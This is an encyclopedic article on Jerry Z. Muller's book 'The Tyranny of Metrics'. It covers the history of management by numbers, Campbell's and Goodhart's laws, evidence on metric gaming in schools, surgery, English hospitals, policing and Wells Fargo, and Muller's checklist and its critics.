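# Jerry Z. Muller's "The Tyranny of Metrics" and its use in debates about AI and proxy gaming

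## Jerry Muller and the history of managing by numbers, up to 2017

*The Tyranny of Metrics*, a short 2018 book by the American historian Jerry Z. Muller, criticizes the habit of judging people and organizations by standardized numbers and attaching rewards or penalties to those numbers. Muller argues that people judged this way work on improving the number, and that the job itself often suffers. His cases come from schools, hospitals, police forces, armies and companies. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken up the book because developers train AI systems to raise a score that stands in for what they want, and a system can raise the score without doing what the developers want.

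A metric is a standardized number used to judge the performance of a person, an organization or a system. Usually it is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. The critic Stefan Collini, reviewing Muller in the London Review of Books, takes an example from a British report on research assessment. The number of times other scientists cite an article can serve as a proxy for its scientific impact, though an article may have an impact that doesn't show up in citations.

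Gaming means raising a metric by means that do not serve, or that harm, the goal behind it. In an article adapted from the book for Knowledge at Wharton, Muller (2018) describes it as pushing up the numbers "in ways that are at odds with" the organization's purpose. The agricultural economist Rolf Mueller (2018), in his *Book Review* of Muller, recalls a faculty that allocated research money using a points system for publications. One professor placed the same paper in a network of syndicated farm journals and collected points for every appearance, earning more than he would have for an article in the best journal of his field.

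### A department chair and his statistics

Muller is professor emeritus of history at the Catholic University of America. For most of his career he wrote about the intellectual history of capitalism and conservatism. His books include *Adam Smith in His Time and Ours* (1993), an anthology of conservative writing (1997), and *The Mind and the Market* (2002), on what European thinkers made of capitalism. In *Foes of Judgment*, a review in The American Scholar, Gary Saul Morson names the sociologist Robert K. Merton as Muller's mentor. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" and often wrote about unintended consequences, so *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018) is less of a departure from Muller's background than it looks.

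Muller was new to management, though, and first encountered it as chair of his department, at the bottom of a long chain of requests for data. Porchlight Books, a bookseller, explains in its review *The Tyranny of Metrics* that the pressure began with a Bush administration commission on higher education and passed through the regional accrediting body and the university's administration to department chairs. The results included new scales for rating graduating seniors, which Muller thought added nothing to what their grades already showed. In the book, according to Theodore Kinni's strategy+business review, *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation*, someone also urged Muller to add more statistical appendixes to a year-long survey of his department, because without them it would look less rigorous than other departments' surveys. The university meanwhile hired more data specialists, and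 eventually a vice president for assessment.

In *The Tyranny of Metrics*, a piece for the website Rorotoko, Muller concedes that some of the reports were useful but says nobody read much of the information. He calls the experience "irritating, not shattering". It made him want to know where the demand came from, so he turned to other people's research. He describes his book as a work of synthesis that draws on psychology, economics, sociology and several other fields.

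Muller published an early version of the argument as *The Costs of Accountability* (2015), an essay in The American Interest. It opens with a search of Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a word occurs in scanned books. Use of "accountability" starts to climb around 1965, and use of "metrics" around 1985. In *Obsessive Measurement Disorder* (2019), the health-policy writer Kip Sullivan repeated the search for "metrics" and got the same curve. Word counts show when the words became popular but cannot show that the practice was new, and Muller's own history of it begins more than a century earlier.

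### Lowe, Taylor and McNamara

In 1862 Robert Lowe, a Liberal member of the British Parliament, proposed that the government fund schools according to their pupils' performance in tests of reading, writing and arithmetic, a scheme historians call payment by results. Lowe wanted value for public money. He had a background in commercial law and, according to Porchlight Books, had also introduced the bill that created limited liability companies. Matthew Arnold, a poet, critic and school inspector, objected that the grant would shrink in the schools that taught the poorest children and needed it most.

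Lowe's grant was an earlier example of managing by numbers more than a source of the later schemes. Rolf Mueller lists Lowe among the "precursors" in Muller's account, but Muller's 2015 essay leaves him out and begins with an American, Frederick Winslow Taylor. The grant shares its design with the later schemes. A distant paymaster, who cannot see into the classroom, picks a few things that a visiting examiner can test and pays according to the marks.

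Taylor was an engineer who, in Sullivan's summary of Muller, studied each action of workers in pig-iron plants, estimated how long it took on average, and proposed to pay faster workers more and slower ones less. To identify the faster workers, a firm needed what Muller calls "an elaborate system for monitoring and controlling the workplace". Taylor called this approach scientific management.

Taylor's system also changed who was supposed to understand the work. Previously, the methods lay in the workmen's own knowledge and skill. Taylor wanted managers to extract that knowledge, turn it into rules and do the planning, which he said "must of necessity under the new system be done by management". This appealed to factory owners because mass production called for uniform methods. One ton of pig iron is also much like another, so counting tons came close to measuring what the owner wanted. In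 most of Muller's later cases, the measure is not so close to the goal.

Robert McNamara took management by numbers beyond business. He was an accountant who at 24 became the youngest professor at Harvard Business School. He was later an executive at the Ford Motor Company, Secretary of Defense, and finally president of the World Bank. His most notorious metric was the count of enemy dead in Vietnam. For Muller, McNamara's career matters as much as the war because he took the same methods to institutions that had almost nothing in common.

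American business schools once prepared students for jobs in particular industries. Citing Rakesh Khurana's history of the schools, Muller writes in The American Interest that from the 1950s on their ideal became the general manager, an expert in quantitative methods who could apply them anywhere. Muller calls the resulting outlook managerialism, the belief that all organizations are fundamentally alike and can be run with the same tools.

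His explanation of why the doctrine spread is the most persuasive part of the history because it identifies a feedback loop. An executive who has spent thirty years rising through one firm knows its products and people, but one who arrives from another industry has to understand the firm quickly, preferably through the same kind of figures used in the last job. As executives changed firms more often, they relied more on standard metrics, which in turn made changing firms look reasonable. Executives also called in consultants, who knew the institution even less well and whose first maxim was "If you can't measure it, you can't manage it." Muller opens his Project Syndicate essay *The Metric God That Failed* with a similar line by the organizational theorist Mason Haire, "What gets measured gets done", which the management writer Tom Peters popularized in 1986.

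### Agency theory and the New Public Management

Economists in business schools provided a theory for the practice, called principal-agent theory or agency theory. An owner (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) who has different interests and whom the owner cannot constantly watch. The owner therefore ties the manager's pay to a result the owner can observe, so that the manager serves the owner's interests by pursuing his own. In the corporation, the owners were shareholders, the results were profit and the share price, and the rewards were bonuses and stock options.

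Muller connects the theory's success to a wider distrust of institutions that began in the 1960s and grew in the 1970s. Many people already suspected that employees look after themselves unless someone measures and pays them properly, and the theory put that suspicion into abstract terms. Its weak point is the choice of result, because the incentive works only as well as the visible result tracks the owner's goal. The fit is close, at least in the short run, for a shareholder who wants a higher share price, but schools and hospitals have no share price.

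The New Public Management applied the theory to government anyway. It was a set of reforms, beginning in the early 1980s, that aimed to make public bodies behave more like businesses. The reforms set performance indicators for employees, tied rewards and penalties to them, and made the figures public. According to Rolf Mueller, Muller's main objection is that the reformers copied the methods of business without its central part, a price paid by customers. Without prices to show whether the people funding a service were getting good value, the reformers had to rely on the indicators.

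In Muller's account, Britain went furthest. In 1987 Margaret Thatcher's government planned to have ministers and officials allocate money to particular universities based on a long list of performance indicators. The historian Elie Kedourie, himself a conservative, could not understand why a Conservative government would do this. He argued that efficiency is always relative to a purpose, and that "a university is not a business." National exercises for grading teaching and research followed, and similar methods reached the National Health Service and the police. Muller told Rorotoko's readers that consultants selling "best practices" then helped take these methods to continental Europe and Asia. He thinks the effect on Chinese science has been particularly bad.

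Christopher Hood and Ruth Dixon examined whether three decades of reform in British central government had met its own aims of producing a state that worked better and cost less. They concluded that it had done neither, according to *The New Public Management*, Hugh Pemberton's 2017 review of their book. Measurement was only one part of the reforms, so we cannot tell from this finding how much of the failure was due to metrics.

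Muller gives several other explanations for the spread of metrics after 1980, without ranking them. One is insecurity among people in authority. He suggests that they trust their own judgment and each other's in a society with an old ruling class, but in a more open society they want numbers to justify their decisions, especially if someone may sue. Another is that the left and right both distrusted the professions, for different reasons.

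Another cause is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. Output per worker rises faster in factories than in teaching or nursing, so schooling and medicine become steadily more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and voters and politicians start asking what they are paying for. The electronic spreadsheet, which arrived in the early 1980s, also contributed by making figures easy to tabulate and manipulate. Greener (2017), in *Performance management that works*, gives computing a similar role in making measurement central to the New Public Management. Of these causes, the spreadsheet best fits the timing of the 1985 upturn, since distrust and rising costs had been around for longer.

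### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

By the time British ministers were planning their indicators, two social scientists had already described how such numbers can become unreliable or do harm. Muller's 2015 essay relies on one of them, the American social psychologist Donald T. Campbell, and dates his formulation to 1975. Campbell was writing about social indicators, the statistics governments use to track conditions in society. He held that the more heavily officials use such an indicator to make decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law therefore covers both the loss of a reliable number and the harm to the activity it measures.

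Goodhart's law comes from the same year and from central banking. Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England, tells the story in a first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and could not do it directly. They looked for something in between that they could manage, and settled on the quantity of money. There are several ways of adding up the money in an economy, and each country naturally chose the total that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the turmoil of 1973–74 might explain some of that, Goodhart allows, but the breakdown seemed worst for the very totals that the banks had chosen as targets. (Part of this could be selection: whichever series has the best record has probably also had some luck.)

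At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, and says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes a blunter version from his 1984 text, in which a regularity "will collapse" when a government relies on it for control. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, which Radix UK's *Big data* quotes, he remarked that he is better known for this throwaway line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

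Goodhart's law can hold even when nobody cheats. The economist G.R. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains this with wedding rings. Suppose that ring sales predict births a year or so later, because people who buy rings tend to marry and people who marry tend to have children. A government that wants fewer births then restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without them, or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears, even though the records are accurate. The correlation depended on how people behaved under the old policy, and the new policy changed their behavior. The economist Robert Lucas made much the same point with more theory behind it, and proposed building people's likely reactions into the model from the start.

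Campbell's law, by contrast, is about people with a stake in the number, who distort the figures or change their work to suit them. An auditor who caught every false entry would remove part of Campbell's problem but would not help with the rings. Real cases often mix the two, however, and CERF's *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy* applies Goodhart's name to both. The link between proxy and objective may change, as it did for the US Federal Reserve when it targeted money growth, or someone may game the proxy, as in the old story of Soviet nail makers who were rewarded by weight and made a few gigantic nails. Goodhart's own later account also goes beyond the statistics, observing that authorities that have set a target like to be seen to meet it and may choose to overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

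The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. Goodhart himself credits her with the restatement, and FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary for researchers, places it on page 308, in a remark about examination performance. Strathern was writing after the reforms of the 1980s had led national bodies to scrutinize universities' teaching, research and administration. Her version doesn't involve a regularity or a second variable, so it is far easier to apply outside economics than Goodhart's original wording. It also covers most of what Campbell had in mind, which helps to explain why later writers so often treat the two laws as one.

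## The 2018 argument and its cases: schools, medicine, policing, the military and business

Campbell and Goodhart gave their warnings more than forty years before Muller's book came out, but managers kept tying rewards to numbers. Muller calls the outlook behind this practice "metric fixation". His definition, which Stefan Collini quotes in the London Review of Books, consists of three beliefs. The first is that numerical indicators built from standardized data can and should replace judgment acquired through experience and talent. The second is that publishing the numbers secures accountability by assuring everyone that an institution is doing what it exists to do. The third is that the best way to motivate people is to tie rewards and penalties to the numbers, whether in money or in reputation.

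Muller defines metric fixation as "the persistence of these beliefs despite their unintended negative consequences", which makes bad results part of the definition. A hospital that pays by results and benefits from it isn't fixated in his sense, so we need the cases, rather than the definition, to judge how often metrics backfire.

Muller does not object to measurement itself, but he cares whether practitioners use the data to improve their own work or outsiders use it to reward and punish them. In an article for Knowledge at Wharton, he contrasts two uses of the same crime reports. A police department may use them to decide where to send its squad cars, which he calls diagnosis. If the department also promotes officers according to the rate of major crime in their district, the officers who write the reports gain by misreporting crime. In his review of the book, Donald Roth similarly separates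 two kinds of damage. He argues that replacing judgment with numbers narrows what decision-makers consider, while combining publicity with rewards gives people a reason to game the metrics.

### How metrics go wrong

Muller sorts the recurring flaws into two groups, which the blog Reading the Markets (2018) lists in full. One group is distorted information, which can occur without dishonesty. Organizations measure what is easiest to measure, or something simple when the outcome they want is complex. They measure inputs instead of outcomes. An official at the American aid agency USAID described reports that gave the number of workshops held because nobody had found a valid way to quantify what the workshops achieved. Organizations also standardize their figures to make them comparable, which loses much of their meaning.

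The other group is gaming. Creaming means improving a score by taking on only the easy cases. People can also lower the standard so that more cases pass, omit or distort data, or cheat. strategy+business repeats Muller's example of omitted data, which comes from hospital readmissions. In 2009 Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people, began publishing which hospitals had unusually many patients return within thirty days, and later fined those hospitals. Hospitals responded by billing many returning patients as outpatients, which kept them out of the count. Muller attributes about half of the fall in readmissions to this.

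Goal displacement is a separate problem from falsification. A teacher who drops civics to drill the mathematics on the test hasn't falsified anything, and the pupils' scores are real. Muller doesn't always distinguish the two. In his Rorotoko piece, he uses "juking the stats", a phrase from the television series *The Wire*, both for distorting results and for moving effort into less productive work. The distinction matters because an audit that can detect false scores won't reveal that a teacher has dropped civics.

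In an essay that first appeared in Aeon, Muller adds several slower harms. One is short-termism, as when a company cuts research and staff training to improve its quarterly report. Another is the time employees spend compiling and reading figures. When people game the figures, the organization adds rules to stop them, which take up more time. Collini gives the example of the 2014 exercise for grading research at British universities, whose guidelines ran to 789 numbered paragraphs plus 23 pages of annexes.

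Muller also thinks that metrics discourage innovation, because a target has to specify something people already know they want. His example is the team of intelligence analysts who located Osama bin Laden. They worked for years, and until they succeeded, their measured productivity would have been zero. But Muller chose this example knowing that the team succeeded. A team that was never going to find anything would have had the same record up to that point, so somebody still has to decide which team to keep funding. Muller acknowledges that the analysts' superiors were taking a large risk. He is more tentative about the economy as a whole, and asks only whether the culture of metrics has contributed to stagnant productivity.

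### Test scores under No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made standardized test scores in mathematics and English the measure of American schools. Teachers' and principals' raises, and sometimes their jobs, depended on the results. In Muller's account, this led to nearly every flaw on his list. Teachers spent less time on untested subjects, such as music and civics, and on the untested parts of English and mathematics. Schools in Texas and Florida raised their average scores by reclassifying weaker pupils as disabled, which excluded them from the average. Mayors and governors made the tests easier or lowered the pass mark. In Atlanta, Chicago, Houston and several other cities, teachers altered answers or threw out the tests of pupils likely to score badly.

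The evidence for cheating is good because investigators can compare answer sheets and question staff, and because the scandals emerged independently in many places. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, list cases in six states, of which only Texas also appears in Muller's reclassification example. They also point out that an honest teacher who takes over a class with falsified scores appears to make the pupils worse when their results return to normal, and may lose the job for it.

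The larger claim, that children's education declined while their scores rose, is harder to establish. Cheating and reclassification can raise scores without any learning, but their existence doesn't show how much of the national rise they caused, or whether pupils who spent more time on tested mathematics learned more of it. A full answer would need results from a second test that carried no rewards or penalties.

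### Surgeons' report cards

Coronary bypass surgery routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for the operation in December 1990 and each surgeon's in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Muller grants that the New York rates fell, but he objects that the published rates covered only patients who had the operation, so a surgeon could improve his rate by turning away the people most likely to die.

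A hypothetical surgeon has 100 patients who need a bypass. Eighty are easy cases, of whom 1% die after the operation, and twenty are hard cases, of whom 15% die. If he operates on everyone, he can expect 0.8 + 3 = 3.8 deaths, a rate of 3.8%. If he refuses the hard cases, he can expect 0.8 deaths among eighty patients, and his published death rate falls to 1%. But if 40% of the patients he refused die, that adds 8 deaths, and expected deaths among the original 100 patients rise from 3.8 to 8.8.

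The result depends on the 40% death rate among the refused patients. If fewer than 15% of them died, because they did well on drugs or found a better surgeon, the refusals would save lives. The example also uses raw death rates, whereas New York and Pennsylvania published risk-adjusted ones, which compare a surgeon's deaths with the number expected given how ill his patients were. Under a perfect adjustment, the surgeon would gain nothing by refusing anyone, because the expected number of deaths would be 3.8 if he took all the patients and 0.8 if he took only the easy ones, and his record would be exactly average either way.

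*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) gives three reasons why surgeons may still avoid sick patients. First, surgeons can see things about a patient that the state's database doesn't record. Second, weak surgeons may do nearly as well as strong ones on healthy patients, so they can hide their weakness by taking easy cases. Third, surgeons perform few operations a year, so a couple of unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation that a couple of lucky survivals would barely improve. The paper cites a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons admitted to accepting only healthier candidates because of report cards.

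Their own study addresses a weakness in the earlier research on New York, most of which had found large improvements. If surgeons turn away sicker patients, deaths among people who have the operation can fall even as deaths among everyone who needed it rise. Dranove and colleagues therefore followed elderly Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so report cards should have little effect on who enters that group. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states over the same years.

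Report cards had some of the benefits their supporters had promised. Patients and hospitals were better matched, with more of the sicker patients going to teaching hospitals, according to the NBER's summary, *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. But surgery shifted toward healthier patients, costs rose, and outcomes worsened, particularly for the sick. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done net harm, "at least in the short run". The result depends on nothing else having pushed the two states off the national trend, but it is the best support Muller has for saying that patients died because of creaming.

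Later studies of other programs are much more favorable to report cards. In California, researchers at UC Davis found that bypass patients were just as ill in 2006 as in 2003, when reporting began, and that the relative risk of death in the highest-risk group had fallen by 26%, according to Medical Xpress' *Study finds public reporting of heart-bypass surgery outcomes in California* (2010). A Pennsylvania study in the American College of Cardiology's *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences* (2011) found that patients avoided badly rated surgeons, but the mix of patients who got the operation did not appear to change.

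*Mandatory public reporting of cardiac surgery outcomes* (Shahian, Torchiana and colleagues, 2019) compared 39,400 operations in Massachusetts from 2003 to 2014 with 1.8 million elsewhere in the US. The risk-adjusted odds of death within thirty days were about a fifth lower in Massachusetts. The state's patients were at least as ill as the national average, which doesn't suggest that surgeons were turning away hard cases. But emergency patients and patients in shock were less common there, partly because of stricter record-keeping, as surgeons and data managers from all the hospitals reviewed each other's coding. The same reviewers checked operations that hospitals had coded as a bypass plus something else, a category the state did not publish. From 2007 to 2014 they moved between a third and two-thirds of these back into the published figures. Some of the miscoding may have been innocent.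 Shahian and colleagues, most of them from Massachusetts hospitals, call the evidence for risk aversion "conflicting and inconclusive".

Neither the California nor the Massachusetts researchers followed the patients whom surgeons refused, so their results don't refute those of Dranove and colleagues. But they make it unlikely that every report card produces as much creaming as the early ones did. In their literature review, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) find modest gains but continuing risk aversion. Surgeons in New York told researchers that they would be less willing to perform a risky bypass, which counts toward their public record, than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, which doesn't. Excluding heart attack patients in shock from the published figures seems to have reduced this reluctance, which suggests that the design of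 the metric matters as well as its publication.

Muller also claims that after the same operation, hospitals keep failing patients alive until day thirty so that their deaths won't count. The studies on this claim contradict each other more directly. Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014) examined 595,089 admissions for major heart surgery and found an abrupt rise in deaths around day 30 with no obvious medical cause. They suggested that the metric might be influencing clinicians, but said further studies would have to establish this. Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample*, looked at 1.7 million surgical admissions at 158 hospitals and found no hospital with a significant rise in deaths in the five days after day 30 compared with the five days before.

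The hospital-by-hospital test by Qiu and colleagues is weaker than it sounds. If they compared five daily death rates with five others, as their description suggests, the smallest p-value the test can produce is about 0.008. Their threshold was 0.00029, so the test could not have flagged any hospital. Their survival curve for all the hospitals together is better evidence, and it showed no jump either. They also report that Hua and colleagues had earlier found no jump among bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York. Muller states the practice as fact, but this evidence supports at most a suspicion.

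### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 the British government began giving every public health care organization in England a star rating based on how well it met government targets. Managers of poorly rated organizations risked public shaming and dismissal. One key target limited waits in accident and emergency departments to four hours. Muller reports that some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside so that their measured wait would start later.

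Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, document the gaming of healthcare targets. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while inspectors took measurements. When a target required a bed within twelve hours of an emergency admission, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. In a third of ambulance trusts, the public bodies that run the ambulances, someone had "corrected" response times to bring them under an eight-minute target. The worst harm came from goal displacement. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

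Bevan and Hood also compared the official figures with what patients remembered. In 2002/03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients reported waiting less than that. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, and the official figure for the earlier year counts trusts while the survey counts people, so the gap of about twenty points isn't an exact measure of gaming. The survey figure rose by eight points, which suggests that waits did get shorter.

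Bevan and Hood accept that some of the improvement may have been genuine, and say they can't tell how much. Nobody audited the figures systematically, and evidence of gaming came to light haphazardly. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, later tested the four-hour target with data from all 155 English hospital trusts. They found dramatic improvements between 2003 and 2006, and no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted.

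The most favorable result for the four-hour target is on patients' survival. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimate that the target cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes, and that doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies' summary of an earlier version of the paper, puts the fall in deaths within a year at 0.3 percentage points, from 9% to 8.7%, or around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The target probably saved lives overall even though staff gamed it in ways that harmed some patients, so counting examples of gaming can't settle whether a metric does more harm than good.

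### Downgraded crimes and the body count

Police are usually judged by the rate of major crime or the share of crimes solved. Officers can lower the reported crime rate by not recording offenses or by downgrading them to misdemeanors. They can raise the number of arrests by picking up street-level drug dealers, who are replaced almost at once, instead of spending months on a case against the people in charge. Muller writes that steering effort toward easily solved crimes is called "skewing" in Britain. Victims of the downgraded crimes get less help, and the department loses the accurate reports it needs to decide where to send its cars.

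In his Rorotoko piece, Muller illustrates this with *The Wire*, whose creators drew on real experience in Baltimore. A drama can make the incentive easy to understand, but it can't show how many crimes real departments downgrade. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare police figures with a separate count, such as a survey of victims.

In Vietnam, American commanders used the number of enemy killed as a proxy for progress because there was no stable front line whose movement could show who was winning. The case is so familiar that Tim Harford mentioned "the Vietnam body count mistake" without explaining it, in a Financial Times line reprinted by the retailer Desertcart. Officers who wanted to look successful had reason to inflate the number or count dead civilians as fighters, and their superiors could rarely check. Even an honest count would have misled them unless the other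 side was running out of replacements. Since no similar war was fought without the metric, we can't separate the harm done by the count from the harm done by the strategy of attrition behind it.

### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers and used cross-selling, the number of extra products it sold to each customer, as a proxy. In Muller's account, the bank set quotas in 2011 that most employees couldn't meet honestly. Those who fell short faced unpaid overtime and the threat of dismissal. Thousands of employees enrolled customers in accounts and cards without telling them. Thomas and Uminsky, citing a 2019 article by Harris and Tayler, put the number of unauthorized deposit and credit card accounts at 3.5 million.

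When the scandal broke in 2016, the bank fired some 5,300 employees, and three public authorities fined it a total of $185 million. The fraud is about as well documented as anything in the book, but its cause is less clear. Thomas and Uminsky blame an unethical sales culture as well as the metric, and the quotas were unattainable, so we can't say whether the same measure with achievable quotas and milder penalties would have produced fraud on this scale.

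## Muller's remedies and the response of critics, from 2018

Muller told an interviewer that *The Tyranny of Metrics* was "by no means" simply a manifesto against performance measurement. He ends the book with a ten-point checklist for deciding whether and how to use a metric. He explains most of the points in *A Cure for our Fixation on Metrics*, a January 2018 essay in The Wall Street Journal. The British education writer David Didau goes through all ten, with advice for schools, in *A measurement checklist* (2018), a post on his blog The Learning Spy.

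### The ten-point checklist

Muller starts with what a manager proposes to measure. He says measurement works better the more its object resembles inanimate matter, because a steel beam doesn't behave differently when an engineer weighs it. People react to being measured, and they react more strongly if rewards or penalties follow. Didau adds that this reaction can help, because teachers who approve of a metric's purpose may act in ways that make it more accurate.

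Several points concern whether a metric is worth having. Muller suspects that the easiest things to measure are often the least significant, and he advises managers to do without a metric that is a poor proxy for what they want to know. One good metric does not justify adding more. Didau explains that metrics of human performance are best at revealing outliers, so a figure that exposes a hopeless teacher may be useless for telling a good one from an average one. Other evidence may already exist. If parents keep requesting a particular teacher, Muller thinks the teacher is probably doing something right, whatever the test scores. The people who demand figures also rarely count the resources needed to produce them, much of which is employees' time.

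Muller also asks who will see the number, what they will do with it, and why they want it. Didau makes a version of this point, arguing that the demand often comes from ignorance. A new head who doesn't know the school takes up other people's time by ordering data about things that somebody in the building could have explained. Didau's remedy is to promote from within, which fits Muller's history of how executives who kept changing firms came to depend on standard metrics.

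Muller advises people designing metrics to ask the teachers, nurses or patrol officers who do the work, because they know what matters in it and are more likely to believe in a metric they helped develop. On the podcast unSILOed, he acknowledged that consulting practitioners takes up their time, so this advice conflicts with his advice on cost.

Rewards are the hardest part of the checklist because every scheme has a drawback. Paying doctors for each procedure encourages them to perform expensive ones that do little good, paying for each patient encourages them to hurry, and paying for successful outcomes tempts them to avoid high-risk patients, a practice known as creaming. (Muller leaves out a flat salary, which removes all three temptations along with any financial reason to work harder.) Muller therefore doesn't think a bad side effect is enough reason to abandon a metric. He says that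 weighing the harm against the good "is a matter of judgment" for the manager. His last point is that not all problems can be solved, and even fewer can be solved with metrics.

The checklist gives no rule for when its answers conflict. England's four-hour emergency target would fail much of it, since ministers imposed the target from above, published the results and put managers' jobs at risk. Yet Gruber, Hoe and Stoye estimate that the target saved lives. A manager who treated the ten points as pass-or-fail tests would have rejected it, and weighing the trade-off would have required evidence that economists produced only years later.

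Quentin Hardy, reviewing the book for the science magazine Undark, considers the checklist its most valuable part, while Roth finds it "a little long and convoluted". The data scientist Emily Gorcenski makes a more serious objection in her 2021 review, *Book Report*. She says Muller omits feedback, by which she means regularly checking whether a metric still works and changing it if it doesn't. Muller does want practitioners to keep helping to interpret the figures, but he offers no procedure for retiring a metric. This omission matters because, under Goodhart's law, a good proxy may stop being reliable once people are judged by it.

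### Metrics that helped

Muller trusts a metric most when practitioners use it to diagnose their own work and nobody's pay or job depends on it. His reasoning, as Collini explains it in the London Review of Books, is about what motivates people. Financial rewards can work well for simple, repetitive tasks that people do mainly for the money. Doctors and teachers also work for the satisfaction of using a skill and the respect of their colleagues, and a metric helps them only if it strengthens their professional judgment. They also gain little by falsifying a metric when the stakes are low. Muller still allows some pressure, and would have organizations show practitioners how they compare with their peers, recognize those who excel and help those who have fallen behind.

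Muller discussed the book for an hour with host Russ Roberts in the EconTalk podcast episode *Jerry Muller on the Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), released on April 16. Shanbhag's *Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), a listener's summary, says Muller believes only a handful of metrics stay useful once organizations adopt them widely. That estimate is more pessimistic than one would expect, given that Muller offers a checklist for choosing metrics.

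His best example of success is a Michigan program to reduce infections from central lines, the catheters that doctors insert into a large vein in the neck or chest to deliver medicine and fluids. Doctors drew up a checklist of five procedures for using the lines, and hospitals monitored whether staff followed it and shared their results. Chivers (2018) reports in *What counts, and what gets counted* that 32,000 people a year died of these infections in American hospitals before the program, and that the infection rate fell by 66% in the hospitals that adopted the procedures. If every hospital had matched that, and deaths had fallen in proportion, about 21,000 fewer people would have died each year.

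Muller attributes the program's success to its appeal to doctors' professional ethos and their wish for their peers' approval, with no threat of punishment. But the checklist also changed what doctors did at the bedside, and it would probably have prevented infections even if the hospitals had not shared their figures. An infection rate is also a very close measure of what doctors want to reduce, whereas a test score is only loosely related to a good education. We can't tell from the 66% figure how much of the success came from keeping the stakes low.

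Gorcenski picks out Muller's account of another useful metric, from the war in Afghanistan. The price of produce from outside a region served as a proxy for the region's stability, because traders charged more when the roads were dangerous. Nobody rewarded or punished the traders for their prices, so they had no reason to distort them.

However, a metric introduced to diagnose problems may later be used to judge people. Roth retells the book's account of Compstat, the crime-mapping program that New York's police pioneered in the 1990s. Commanders used the maps to send officers where crime was worst, and many people credit the program with part of the city's large fall in violent crime. Over time, commanders came under pressure to lower the numbers themselves. They gave their subordinates quotas, and officers downgraded charges and stopped and frisked people with little regard for the law.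 Every later manager would also have to follow Muller's advice to keep the stakes low, but a manager who has a reliable metric will be tempted to use it to reward people.

### Transparency in diplomacy and marriage

Muller goes well beyond metrics in *When Transparency Is the Enemy of Performance*, a chapter on politics, diplomacy, intelligence and marriage. His core argument, in a passage that the magazine Comment quotes, is that many arrangements between states, and between spouses, work only as long as they remain ambiguous. "Clarity and publicity kill," he writes. Negotiators usually have to compromise on principles to find wording that lets each side save face. If someone publishes exactly what each side gave up, neither can defend the deal to its own supporters.

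Muller also argues that Chelsea Manning's and Edward Snowden's leaks of classified documents damaged the American government's reputation and its ability to operate. Gorcenski calls this debatable and says it is his only argument for less transparency, and that he overlooks the better one about negotiation. She accepts, though, that people need some privacy to try out ideas. Her example is the city council of Charlottesville, Virginia, which was legally required to hold a "bonding" retreat in public and became a joke on Twitter. She doubts that meeting in private would have made the council much more effective.

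The comparison between government secrecy and what a married couple leaves unsaid fails because a government keeps its secrets from the people who fund it and can vote it out, whereas a couple's neighbors don't pay for the marriage. The economist Pierre Lemieux, reviewing Muller in the Cato Institute's magazine Regulation, argues that officials must be open about what they spend and achieve because taxpayers have no choice about paying. He adds James Madison's point that the people who govern are not angels.

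Muller argues convincingly that publicity during negotiations can prevent an agreement that both sides would prefer to none. But this does not justify hiding the outcome, since voters can judge a treaty without having heard the talks. Intelligence is a harder case because publishing even a success may expose the source, so a small group of overseers has to act for the public. Muller's argument is weakest on policing. Gorcenski objects that he treats the police only as preventers of crime and never asks how the public should hold them to account. A police department would prefer, for example, to use a count of unlawful frisks only internally.

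### The charge of anecdote

Hardy, an editor at Google Cloud and formerly of The New York Times, thinks Muller depends too much on anecdotes, such as those about a British fund manager who stopped paying bonuses and two British policemen who criticized how their colleagues recorded crime. He also faults Muller for defending grades as a sufficient measure of students when a C, supposedly the mark for average work, is now rarer at American colleges than an A. Collini, in a largely favorable review for the London Review of Books, expects specialists would give a more positive account of metrics and ask how more careful procedures could have prevented the failures.

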